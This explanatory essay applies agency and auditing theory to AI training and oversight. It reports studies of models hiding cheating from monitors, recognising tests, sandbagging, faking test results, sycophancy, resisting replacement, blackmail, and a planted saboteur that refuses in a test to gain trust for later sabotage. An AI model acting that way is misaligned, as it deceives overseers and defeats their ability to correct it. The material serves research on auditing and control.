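A sergeant who rode along with the officer can use what he saw to decide her bonus or next assignment, even if he could never prove it to a disciplinary board. He can also consider things no checklist covers, such as how she handled a quarrel, so his judgement can reduce the distortion that Holmström and Milgrom described.

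It is hard to make the evaluator judge honestly. If the department saves money whenever he rates an officer badly, it has a reason to encourage bad ratings, and no court can establish that a rating was false. MacLeod and Tan explain that such arrangements must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that the agent must be able to penalise the principal for an unfair evaluation, for instance by withdrawing her cooperation. If losing an officer's goodwill would cost the department 2,000, she can believe a promise of a 1,000 bonus but not one of 3,000. Subjective judgement therefore works best in long relationships that both sides want to continue.

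Even then, it leads to some conflict, because the sergeant and the officer may honestly disagree about how well she did, and she may punish a rating that he believed was fair. According to MacLeod and Tan, in the best arrangement her pay depends only on his assessment, and she retaliates only when she has good evidence that he misreported it. They also cite research showing that when only the principal can judge performance, delaying payment helps, for example by paying a bonus yearly instead of weekly.

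Supervisors' judgement is least useful when the agent knows much more than they do. A car owner may see that a mechanic has done a lot of work without knowing whether the car needed it. The mechanic can plan the unnecessary repair and the false explanation together, which MacLeod and Tan call guile. Guile makes it much harder to design a contract that keeps an expert honest. The owner would do better to audit the work by paying a second mechanic to inspect the car.

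## Do audits give an AI system the right incentives?

A manager who asks an AI system to fix a computer program is in much the same position as the car owner. She gets back several thousand lines of code and a report that the program now passes its tests. She may not know whether the system ran the tests (hidden effort), and she may not be able to tell whether the code is right (hidden output).

Such a system is usually an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out many steps unsupervised. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), AI agents work faster than people can meaningfully review their work, and their reports sometimes conceal failures.

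Unlike the officer on night patrol, an AI agent can leave a log of every step it takes, so its effort goes unobserved mostly because reading the log takes so much work. But the log can be misleading or incomplete. A model's written reasoning does not always match what it goes on to do, and when several agents share a job, no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning behind a decision, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

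Correcting an agent's work can also hide how accurate it was. Suppose an agent gets two-thirds of its answers right and reviewers catch and fix 70% of its errors. Customers then receive correct answers 90% of the time, and a company that looks only at those answers will trust the agent too much. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking and argues that a company should use the agent's record before correction to decide how much to delegate.

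### Training by reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, they give it a prompt, let it write responses and give each one a score, called the reward. They then adjust the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's own training this way. People cannot score millions of responses, so developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to predict which responses people would prefer.

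A model can earn reward for work that only looks right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a small example. A model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to a rule, but the program that scored its answers checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn the full reward by copying it. The experimenters then audited accepted answers, choosing them at random and examining them in full. Copying became less common and correct answers more common, whether the audits covered all the accepted answers, half of them or a quarter.

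The parts of the auditing model carry over roughly as follows.

| Part of the model | Police officer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from carelessness | Trouble saved | Extra reward that a shortcut earns in training |
| Penalty | Fine, lost promotion or dismissal | Lower reward, retraining or withdrawal from use |
| Audit | A detective reinvestigates a stop | A person or a better scoring system examines an answer closely |
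| Complaint | A suspect objects | A user gives a low rating |
| Commitment | The department's promise to audit | A program that selects and audits cases automatically |

Suppose that cheating earns 1 unit of reward more than honest work, that audits cover 5% of cases, and that an audit detects cheating 60% of the time. A cheating response then has a 3% chance of being caught, so cheating stops paying only if

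0.05 × 0.6 × D > 1

The penalty D must therefore exceed about 33. If audits also wrongly flag 10% of honest responses, D must exceed 40. This requirement is the simpler form of the effort condition, because the audit checks directly for cheating.

The multitask problem also applies to AI systems. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's approach to AI training and concludes that a system will put too little effort into any quality that the evaluation does not measure. If auditors check whether code runs but not whether another programmer could maintain it, a penalty of 33 gives the system no incentive to make the code maintainable.

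### Why enormous penalties work badly

Most objections to Becker's policy of rare audits and huge penalties seem not to apply to AI systems. A reward is a number, so a developer can set a penalty of 33,000 as easily as one of 33. An AI system has no savings to exhaust, no jury will refuse to convict it, and the developer does not have to pay it extra for the risk of an unfair fine.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the policy on a small language model in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. An ordinary reward model scored most of its answers. A random share went to a pair of more accurate reward models, which replaced the ordinary score with their own and imposed a fine if the ordinary score had been much too high. Wang and colleagues varied the audit rate and the fine but kept their product the same, so Becker's theory predicted equal deterrence. Two judge models from an unrelated family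 then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning.

| Audit rate | Size of fine | How often judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | About 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% | None, only the corrected score | 68.0% |

Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones. The preference rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). The last row suggests most of the benefit at a 5% audit rate came from the fines rather than the more accurate scores. Wang and colleagues did not run this check at 20%, where accurate scores made up a larger part of the training.

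They attribute part of the result to noise. A model learns from one batch of responses at a time, and a rare, huge penalty can dominate a batch. Suppose a batch contains 100 cheating responses, each with a 3% chance of being caught. In about 5% of such batches, the auditors catch none, and training reinforces all the cheating. In about 8%, they catch at least six, twice the average. If the auditors checked every response, they would catch about 60 each time, and a penalty just above 1.7 would be enough.

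The experiment used models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have, and tested each audit rate only three times. Larger batches would also reduce the noise. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that huge penalties have no downside, but it doesn't show what audit rate a large developer should choose.

False alarms also do a different kind of harm when the agent is an AI model. If auditors sometimes condemn a careful officer's good work, she wants higher pay, whereas a model learns to do less of whatever they condemned. If they often condemn correct answers to hard questions, training will favour refusing to answer. Wang and colleagues found an extreme case of this without audits. One of their ordinary reward models favoured answers that explained how to look something up, and models trained on it left 67% to 98% of simple factual questions unanswered.

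### A change in behaviour, not a threat

An officer takes care because she expects to suffer if she is caught being careless. Training can change an AI system's behaviour without any such expectation. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that a system has an incentive to do something if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. They do not assume that the system reasons about rewards.

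A penalty can only discourage behaviour that occurs during training and that auditors catch. If a model never has an opportunity to falsify accounts in training, no penalty will have taught it not to. A police officer can understand that a new audit policy covers all her stops, but a model penalised for faking test results may or may not become more honest about legal research. Once the model is in use, an audit does not change it until the developer acts on the finding.

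Training on what auditors catch can also teach a model to hide its cheating. Suppose the audit rate is 5%, cheating gains 1, the penalty for being caught is 50, and a model can cheat in a way that cuts the detection rate from 60% to 20%. On average, open cheating then earns 1 − 0.05 × 0.6 × 50 = −0.5, and hidden cheating earns 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 50 = +0.5. Honest work earns 0, so training favours hidden cheating. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning taught it to conceal its intentions.

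Withdrawing a model from use resembles dismissing an employee, but it works mainly by removing a bad agent. The withdrawn model learns nothing, and the next one improves only if the developer trains or selects it differently. The threat of withdrawal could deter a model, but the evidence on whether it affects a model's behaviour is mixed.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gave two models 60 tasks in 240 runs and found that adding incentives to the prompt had no detectable effect on their success rate (p = 0.62), though 240 runs could easily be too few to detect a small effect. A policy that allocated more computing resources to hard tasks raised success on the hardest group from 60% to 100%, at almost five times the cost, so many of the failures in that group came from a lack of resources rather than motivation.

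Other experiments suggest that threats can make behaviour worse. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, describe simulations in which models from several developers acted against their principals when they learned that they were about to be replaced. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) mentions systems that resorted to blackmail and others that hid their abilities. An operator that threatens to withdraw a system may therefore provoke the misconduct it wants to prevent.

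### When the system can tell which cases are audited

AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, whereas the officer cannot tell which stops the detectives will reinvestigate. If audited cases look different from ordinary ones, training can produce a model that works honestly on audited cases and cheats on the rest. This can happen even if the model does not understand what an audit is, as long as the difference predicts the reward.

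Suppose again that audits cover 5% of cases, but the model recognises four-fifths of the audits. Of every 100 cases, 4 are recognisable audits and 96 look ordinary, and only 1 of those 96 is an audit. The audit rate among ordinary-looking cases is therefore about 1%, so the penalty has to exceed 160 instead of 33 to deter cheating in them. If the model recognised every audit, no penalty would deter cheating in the other cases.

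A principal can respond by making tests and real work look alike. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses a principal who can hide from an AI system whether a task is real or a test. A system with bad aims may then reveal itself during a test, or behave well during real work in case it is a test. These benefits last only as long as the system cannot tell tests from real work.

If an audit rule is predictable, a model may learn to avoid audits even when it cannot see them. Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only answers on which two ordinary reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. The trained model produced 3.7% more answers than expected just below that threshold, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. This gap could be due to chance. The model also did not escape audits overall, since the share of audited answers rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Per audit,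 the targeted and random methods improved the answers by about the same amount.

Choosing which cases to audit based on the agent's own report is particularly risky. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies models that must report which factors influenced a decision. When reporting certain factors attracted audits, a simulated agent that maximised its score left them out even though they had mattered. It reported truthfully again once every case had some minimum chance of being audited, whatever the report said. Five real language models shifted in the same direction, but the evidence from them is only suggestive. Chilean officials avoided auctions for a similar reason.

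### Automatic audits and identical agents

The police department was tempted to break its promise to audit. A company that runs an AI system can write a program that picks 5% of outputs at random, sends them to an auditor and adjusts the reward. The program will run the selected audits even when they are unlikely to find anything. During training, the company also cannot save money by announcing audits and not carrying them out, because only audits that take place affect what the model learns.

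The problem comes back if the auditor is itself a model trained by reward. Agarwal and colleagues study two models, one that solves problems and one that decides whether to audit the solutions. If the auditor earns reward for catching errors and loses some for each audit, the two models are playing the inspection game, so a heavier penalty for the solver reduces auditing but not errors.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the equilibrium of this game is generally unstable for models that learn gradually, so they had a third program keep adjusting both models' rewards. In tests on programming problems, this cut confident wrong answers by up to 52% compared with the best alternatives they tried. A company could also fix the audit rate instead of letting the auditor choose it. In either case, the company can still change the audit program when audits become too expensive.

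Unlike an official, an AI model can also run as thousands of copies at the same time. A department that spreads 200 audits over 100 officers has an average of two audits each, whereas 200 audited answers from copies of one model are all evidence about the same agent. If none of the 200 contains an error, the model's error rate is probably below 1.5%, although only for that version and that mix of tasks. If the audits do find errors, the company can correct every copy at once.

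But the copies also share their faults. A fault in a popular model affects everyone who uses it, whereas a careless officer mishandles only her own stops. Bohren and Kravitz's online workers checked one another, but shared faults make this less useful with copies. If two people are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1% of cases. Two copies of a model with the same error rate could both be wrong in as many as 10% of cases, and they might give the same wrong answer. Azevedo similarly notes that errors tend to occur together when several parts of an AI system depend on the same source.

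Using a different model as the auditor helps only if its faults differ from those of the model it audits. Wang and colleagues found that reward models scored answers from their own family of models about 0.1 standard deviations too high compared with answers from other families. Training did not widen this gap, and the amount of data used to train the reward model mattered much more than its family.

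### User ratings as complaints

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down is like a complaint, and how useful it is depends on what the user knows and wants. Someone who asks for a program and gets one that doesn't run has every reason to say so, like the customer who received the wrong shoes. Someone who asks whether his business plan is good may be more like the visa applicant, because he hopes to hear "yes" whether or not the plan is good.

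Suppose a chatbot assesses business plans correctly 80% of the time. When it judges a plan to be bad, it can give a critical answer or a flattering one. Users give a thumbs-down to 30% of critical answers and 5% of flattering ones, whether or not the answer is right, and each thumbs-down reduces the reward by 1 unit. Critical answers therefore lose 0.3 units on average and flattering ones lose 0.05, so training favours flattery.

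Auditing only answers with a thumbs-down makes matters worse. Even perfect auditors would find an error in 6% of critical answers (30% × 20%) but in only 4% of flattering ones (5% × 80%). The truth-telling condition fails, and a heavier penalty for errors makes flattery even more attractive. If the company instead audits a random 5% of all answers, it finds an error in 1% of critical answers and 4% of flattering ones. A penalty above about 8.3 then makes honesty more rewarding than flattery.

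The chatbot is worse off than the visa officer in one respect. In Prendergast's model, a complaint hurts the officer only if an audit confirms it, whereas a thumbs-down lowers the chatbot's reward even when its criticism was correct.

OpenAI does not describe user ratings in these terms, but the analogy fits well with its account of an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

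OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so we cannot tell from its account how much of the sycophancy they caused.

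The checks before release had a similar bias. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. The standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, which in Prendergast's terms means auditing the answers that nobody complains about. It also promised to let problems of behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

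A later experiment suggests that sycophancy grows only if the reward favours it. Wang and colleagues asked their models 300 factual questions, sometimes suggesting a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the suggestion raised the share of wrong answers by 57 to 64 percentage points. After it, the increase was 49 to 67 points, so sycophancy was common but had hardly changed. The ordinary reward models had scored sycophantic answers about the same as others, while the more accurate ones had scored them much lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that sycophancy would have grown under a reward model that favoured agreement, but they did not test one.

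### Does agency theory apply to AI?

Economists use the term "agency rent" for what an agent gains because the principal cannot fully observe it. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that the principal's loss to agency rent should grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If an AI system produces 100 and its principal loses 10 of that, the principal of a system that produces 200 should lose about 20, and would still be better off. Hanson was responding to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who he thought feared that agency losses could become so large that people would be worse off than without AI. Hanson thought the economic literature did not support this fear.

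Carlier and Davidson argued in 2020 that the principal-agent literature offers little evidence either way about the danger from AI systems. Christiano had told them that he expected ordinary rents, and that the danger was what AI systems might later do with the influence those rents gave them. Agency models do not cover that later stage. They also usually assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they cannot represent a system that finds a harmful method nobody had thought of. They rarely consider an agent more capable than the principal, and Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational of the two. Hanson maintained that such models do not show much larger rents.

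Nearly all these models also assume that someone can enforce the contract. Auditing depends on enforcement too, because a penalty is useless against an agent that can stop its principal from imposing it. Carlier and Davidson thought enforcement was plausible while AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other powerful systems help enforce the rules.

More recent papers disagree about whether an AI agent has interests of its own. Rauba and colleagues argue that agents built on language models hold private information and can acquire goals that nobody gave them, such as avoiding replacement. They conclude that developers should treat these systems as agents in the economic sense. Much of their evidence comes from simulated situations designed to create a conflict. Su uses the same economic theory but does not claim that AI agents have needs, feelings or a subjective utility. *Teaming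 Up with AI* describes a middle possibility, in which a system picks up contradictory goals from different sources and pursues one at the user's expense.

During training, the effort condition requires only that behaviour responds to reward, so it does not depend on who is right. The disagreement matters more once a system is in use, because a system with lasting goals might behave well during audits to protect those goals from retraining.

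Harm can also occur when interests do not conflict. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that shares its supervisor's aims and detects that a shelf is about to collapse. The supervisor cannot see the hazard. She thinks there is a 30% chance that taking an item from the shelf is dangerous, with a loss of 840, and a 70% chance that it is safe, with a gain of 430. On average she expects a gain of 49, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked her first. Asking lowers the payoff, so the robot takes the item without asking, and the shelf collapses. A penalty for hiding information would not help, because asking would not have changed her decision. She first needs a reason to believe that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard.

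## Can auditors find what is wrong with an AI system's work?

The penalty of 33 in the earlier example deters cheating only if auditors catch 60% of it. The real detection rate for AI systems is hard to measure, because the faults that auditors miss go unrecorded. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and test whether auditors who do not know what it is can find it. They call this an auditing game.

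### Looking for a planted fault

The best-known game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Marks and co-authors trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the hidden aim. The team that failed could only prompt the model, while the others could also study its internal workings and training data.

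Once people have played a game, they know the answer and cannot play it again, and expert auditors are scarce. The AI company Anthropic therefore built AI auditors, which can start afresh as often as needed. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI auditor working alone solved the Marks game only 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings, they solved it 42% of the time. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the auditor, so both figures may overstate its ability.

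AuditBench tests auditors on many faults instead of one, using 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. Some models flatter every user, some invent citations, and some "solve" impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to reveal their planted behaviour. An AI auditor could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then had ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if at least one was right.

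| What the AI auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and the results of an automated series of tests | 30.9% |
| Chat and a second model that writes many openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Two of these tools made the auditor perform worse. With the honesty tool, models claimed faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads. When the auditor had the test results, it spent its time on the problems in them and missed others that it would have found by chatting with the models.

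The best tool worked mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and its success rate on those models was above 80%. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

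Newer tools have improved on some of these results. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a better honesty tool raised the success rate from about 43% to between 83% and 91%, but only on models trained on documents, which are the easier half of the benchmark. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues added a small trained component that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour. Their auditor succeeded 59% of the time across all 56 models. They report 53% for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, so the lead may be small.

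Shenoy and colleagues also tried their component on a copy of the Marks model. It revealed 16 of the model's 52 planted habits but never the aim behind them. If the developer penalised only those 16 habits, the model might keep the aim and pursue it through the other 36.

It is unclear whether real faults are easier or harder to find than planted ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave traces that auditors can detect, which would make planted faults easier to find. But many real faults occur in models that have not been trained to avoid confessing them, which would make those faults easier to find.

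*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examines a fault that nobody had planted. The freely available model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run, which the manager in the previous section would want to know. Kane and colleagues' ordinary test prompts did not reveal this, and other researchers had found it only through a very large search.

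Their method trains a model briefly on blatant examples of the suspected fault, with only a small share of its adjustable parameters free to change. A model that already has the tendency should learn the fault faster. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the model's rating for false claims about running code reached 64% of its level under unrestricted training. The figure was zero for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, two faults that the earlier search had not found.

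An auditor using this method has to suspect the right fault but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### False alarms

AuditBench measures the detection rate s but not the false alarm rate f, because every model in it has a planted fault. An auditor who said that every model had some fault would always be right. Incentives depend on the difference s − f, so a useful test must also include models without the fault.

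*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which auditors spent 160 person-hours on five models. They caught one of the two that were hiding their abilities and wrongly accused all three that were not, so the detection rate s was 0.5 and the false accusation rate f was 1. A developer that penalised models based on these findings would have favoured the ones hiding their abilities. Five models are far too few to estimate either rate, but the result shows that a long audit can be worse than none.

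Auditors did much better in a game that Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Anthropic trained three versions of its Claude model to sabotage the company's own work and mixed them with two harmless versions. A human researcher working with an AI auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The task was easier because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

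On its own, the AI auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although it had found the evidence against the other two. It produced about 2,100 test conversations and almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. But it left these findings out of its overall report, and the two saboteurs' average scores looked much like those of the harmless models, which also misbehaved in scattered ways. The human found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

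Averages are a poor way to look for rare misconduct. If 20 conversations out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.1. An audit report should therefore include the worst individual cases as well as the averages.

### When a model recognises a test

A random audit measures the error rate only if the audited cases resemble the rest. The police department ensures this by randomly selecting stops after they are over, when the officer can no longer change what she did. A company can audit a model's finished work the same way, but to check whether the model is safe before anyone uses it, the company has to invent test cases. Evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for these invented cases, because the model may detect that they are artificial.

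Suppose a model cheats in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Auditors will then see cheating in only 2% of their tests. If 300 tests instead reveal no cheating, the rule of three would normally put the true rate below about 1%. But only about 60 of those tests looked like real work to the model, so the upper limit is about 5%. If the model recognised every test, the results would put no limit on how often the model cheats in real tasks.

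For example, in one test an employee pressed one of Anthropic's saboteurs to release another AI model without authorisation. In its private reasoning, the saboteur mentioned its hidden goal of sabotage, considered whether the situation was a test, and noted that refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, so an auditor who saw only its reply would have approved of that reply.

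AI models now recognise tests often enough to disrupt audits. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run at OpenAI. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) also reports that leading models can often tell when they are being evaluated. Its benchmark measures how easy particular tests are to recognise, so developers can find the ones that need improving.

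Smaller models that anyone can download are worse at telling test conversations from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) scored such models by the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

Size explained little of the difference between models. A model ten times as large scored only about 0.07 higher, while training to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found that in two model families, the internal signs of awareness did not grow steadily with size, and sometimes shrank. It is therefore unsafe to assume a smaller model will be unaware of tests.

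Most figures on evaluation awareness count only cases where a model mentions the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this gives a lower bound, since a model may notice the test without saying so.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested but didn't say so. They trained one model to describe Claude's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description, so a description scored well only if it preserved information about the activity. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of conversations. In 7 of those 10 sets, Claude never mentioned being tested.

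The descriptions are an unreliable record of what the model had noticed. They often contain invented details, and indicated awareness in 4% of ordinary coding conversations. In one test, they indicated less awareness than the model had openly expressed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, but not to estimate how often a model is aware.

Making tests look more like real requests may partly help. In one such comparison, the researchers rewrote 11 sets of tests this way, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every set, although several of the differences could be due to chance. A model that is aware of being tested does not necessarily behave differently, so auditors also have to compare its conduct in tests with its conduct in real work.

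### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is the closest an auditor can get to watching the agent work. It can show that a model considered a difficulty and then ignored it, or that it never ran the tests it claims to have run. In the case of the saboteur, it showed that the model had a bad aim even though its answer was good.

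But a model can leave things out of its reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did with its awareness of tests. An admission is therefore a reason to investigate a case, but clean reasoning is weaker evidence and does not justify skipping one.

OpenAI argues that the systems that grade a model's answers should not see its reasoning during training, although the informativeness principle suggests that a developer should also use that reasoning to set the model's reward. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions, so the developer would lose its best evidence without getting better work.

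The informativeness principle assumes that the link between evidence and the agent's effort stays the same when the principal starts basing pay on that evidence. But a model whose reward depends on its reasoning can learn to write whatever the grader scores highly, much like an officer who phones the witness only so that the call appears in the telephone record. The developer can keep the evidence useful by reading the reasoning without rewarding or penalising it. Even then, a developer that repeatedly retrains models until their reasoning shows no sign of a problem may select models that reveal less.

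This evidence may also become less useful for other reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, meaning that observers could learn less about what the model was doing from its reasoning.

### The cost of human review

Even when the evidence is available, someone has to read it. Suppose an AI agent writes 6,000 lines of code a day and a careful programmer can review 300 lines an hour. Reviewing each day's code takes 20 hours, which is more than two full-time reviewers can do in a day.

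The company could review a random tenth of the lines in two hours, but code is harder to sample than police stops. Many faults come from how two distant parts of a program interact. If a reviewer can see such a fault only by reading both parts, a random tenth of the lines gives her about a 1% chance of finding it. She would do better to pick one task in ten at random and review everything the agent did for it.

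For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use AI agents for programming. The developers controlled the agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with them, watching them work and reviewing the results. But they found agent-written code hard to review, and some took the shortcut of treating a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

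A passed test is weak evidence if the agent can see the test or wrote it. The AuditBench models that faked their test results would deceive a reviewer who relied on tests alone. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company, so the interviews don't show how common these habits are. But most of the developers had at least seven years' experience, and less experienced people probably find the work harder to check.

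Agents also ask their users to approve individual steps. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, users who get many such requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading them closely. People also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and more readily if they see it before forming their own view.

The same paper argues that reviewers become less competent as they delegate more. It builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practices the task, and the less able she is to step in when the machine fails. If this holds for AI agents, a company's detection rate will fall over time even if its agents and procedures stay the same. Developers who train new models on users' approvals may also worsen the problem by teaching the models to produce whatever tired reviewers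 let through. Much of the evidence comes from research on other kinds of automation, so the speed of the decline is uncertain.

The paper suggests rotating reviewers and giving them regular practice in the underlying work. A company could also use the researchers' method of planting known errors in the code it sends for review. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is roughly 60%, and the company will notice if it later drops to 30%. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's own, or reviewers may learn to recognise them the way models recognise tests.

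### AI systems as auditors

Companies can spend less staff time on review by having AI systems do most of it, but someone still has to check what the systems find. Another of Anthropic's AI auditors found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations, and a person then had to read the suspicious ones. At a minute each, the 2,100 conversations from the sabotage game would take 35 hours to read. The human auditor needed less than two hours because he used the AI auditor's scores to decide where to look.

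AI auditors also make mistakes. In AuditBench, they often failed to use the tools they had or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. A developer can reduce such errors by giving auditors better instructions or running more auditors. Errors that an auditor shares with the model it audits are harder to correct.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested AI auditors on the work of agents that were trying to improve machine-learning programs for scientific problems. Three auditors, each from a different company's model family, examined five cases in which an agent was known to have gamed its evaluation, and each auditor caught all five. In a further 40 cases, all three audited the same work, and the researchers found no sign that an auditor favoured agents from its own family.

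This is encouraging, but the gaming in the five cases was obvious. Five successes out of five are also compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 55%. And if all three auditors miss the same kind of problem, comparing them with one another will not reveal it.

To show that auditors share a blind spot, someone else must have found the faults they miss. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used five AI models to look for known errors in tasks used to test AI agents. In one set of 50 tasks, the five together correctly identified 83.3% of the errors, or 87.5% when they also saw summaries of how agents had handled the tasks. All five missed the same error both times, an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio". One case is not enough to tell whether the models share a weakness or the error was hard to spot. One model also produced more than 100 findings on the 50 tasks, each of which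 needs checking before anyone acts on it.

A company that relies on AI auditors can look for shared errors by having people recheck a random sample of the work that every AI auditor passed, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the pollution auditors' readings. If people recheck 300 of 10,000 approved tasks and find nothing wrong, the AI auditors have probably let through fewer than 100 faulty ones. That estimate assumes that people catch every fault in the tasks they recheck. If they catch only 60%, the limit rises to about 167.

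## Can outside audits control AI companies?

The companies that build AI systems are also agents. Their principal is the public, usually represented by the state. The public wants these companies to take care that their systems do no serious harm, but it can't observe how much care they take or how much risk results. Suppose carelessness raises a company's yearly risk of causing a disaster from 1% to 5%. A careful company then has a 99% chance of causing no disaster in a given year, and a careless one has a 95% chance, so a year without a disaster is very weak evidence of care.

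The public could have outsiders examine AI companies before anything goes wrong. The alternative is to wait for a disaster and punish the company afterwards, but the damage might be far greater than the company could pay for.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Outsiders can examine a company's models or its practices. In a model test, they give the model questions or tasks and study what it does. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In an audit of practices, outsiders check whether the company ran the tests it promised, acted on the results and kept its monitoring switched on. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, similarly distinguishes assessors who apply independent methods from those who check how a developer did its own assessments and whether these support its conclusions.

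Testing a model provides evidence about output, but only for the version tested and the situations the evaluators tried. An audit of a company's practices comes closer to revealing effort, so a company that did what it promised should pass. But the auditors may mostly check paperwork, and a company that follows a bad safety plan exactly can still pass.

The launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows why testing a model may not be enough on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a general way around the model's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had only the company's word that the fix worked.

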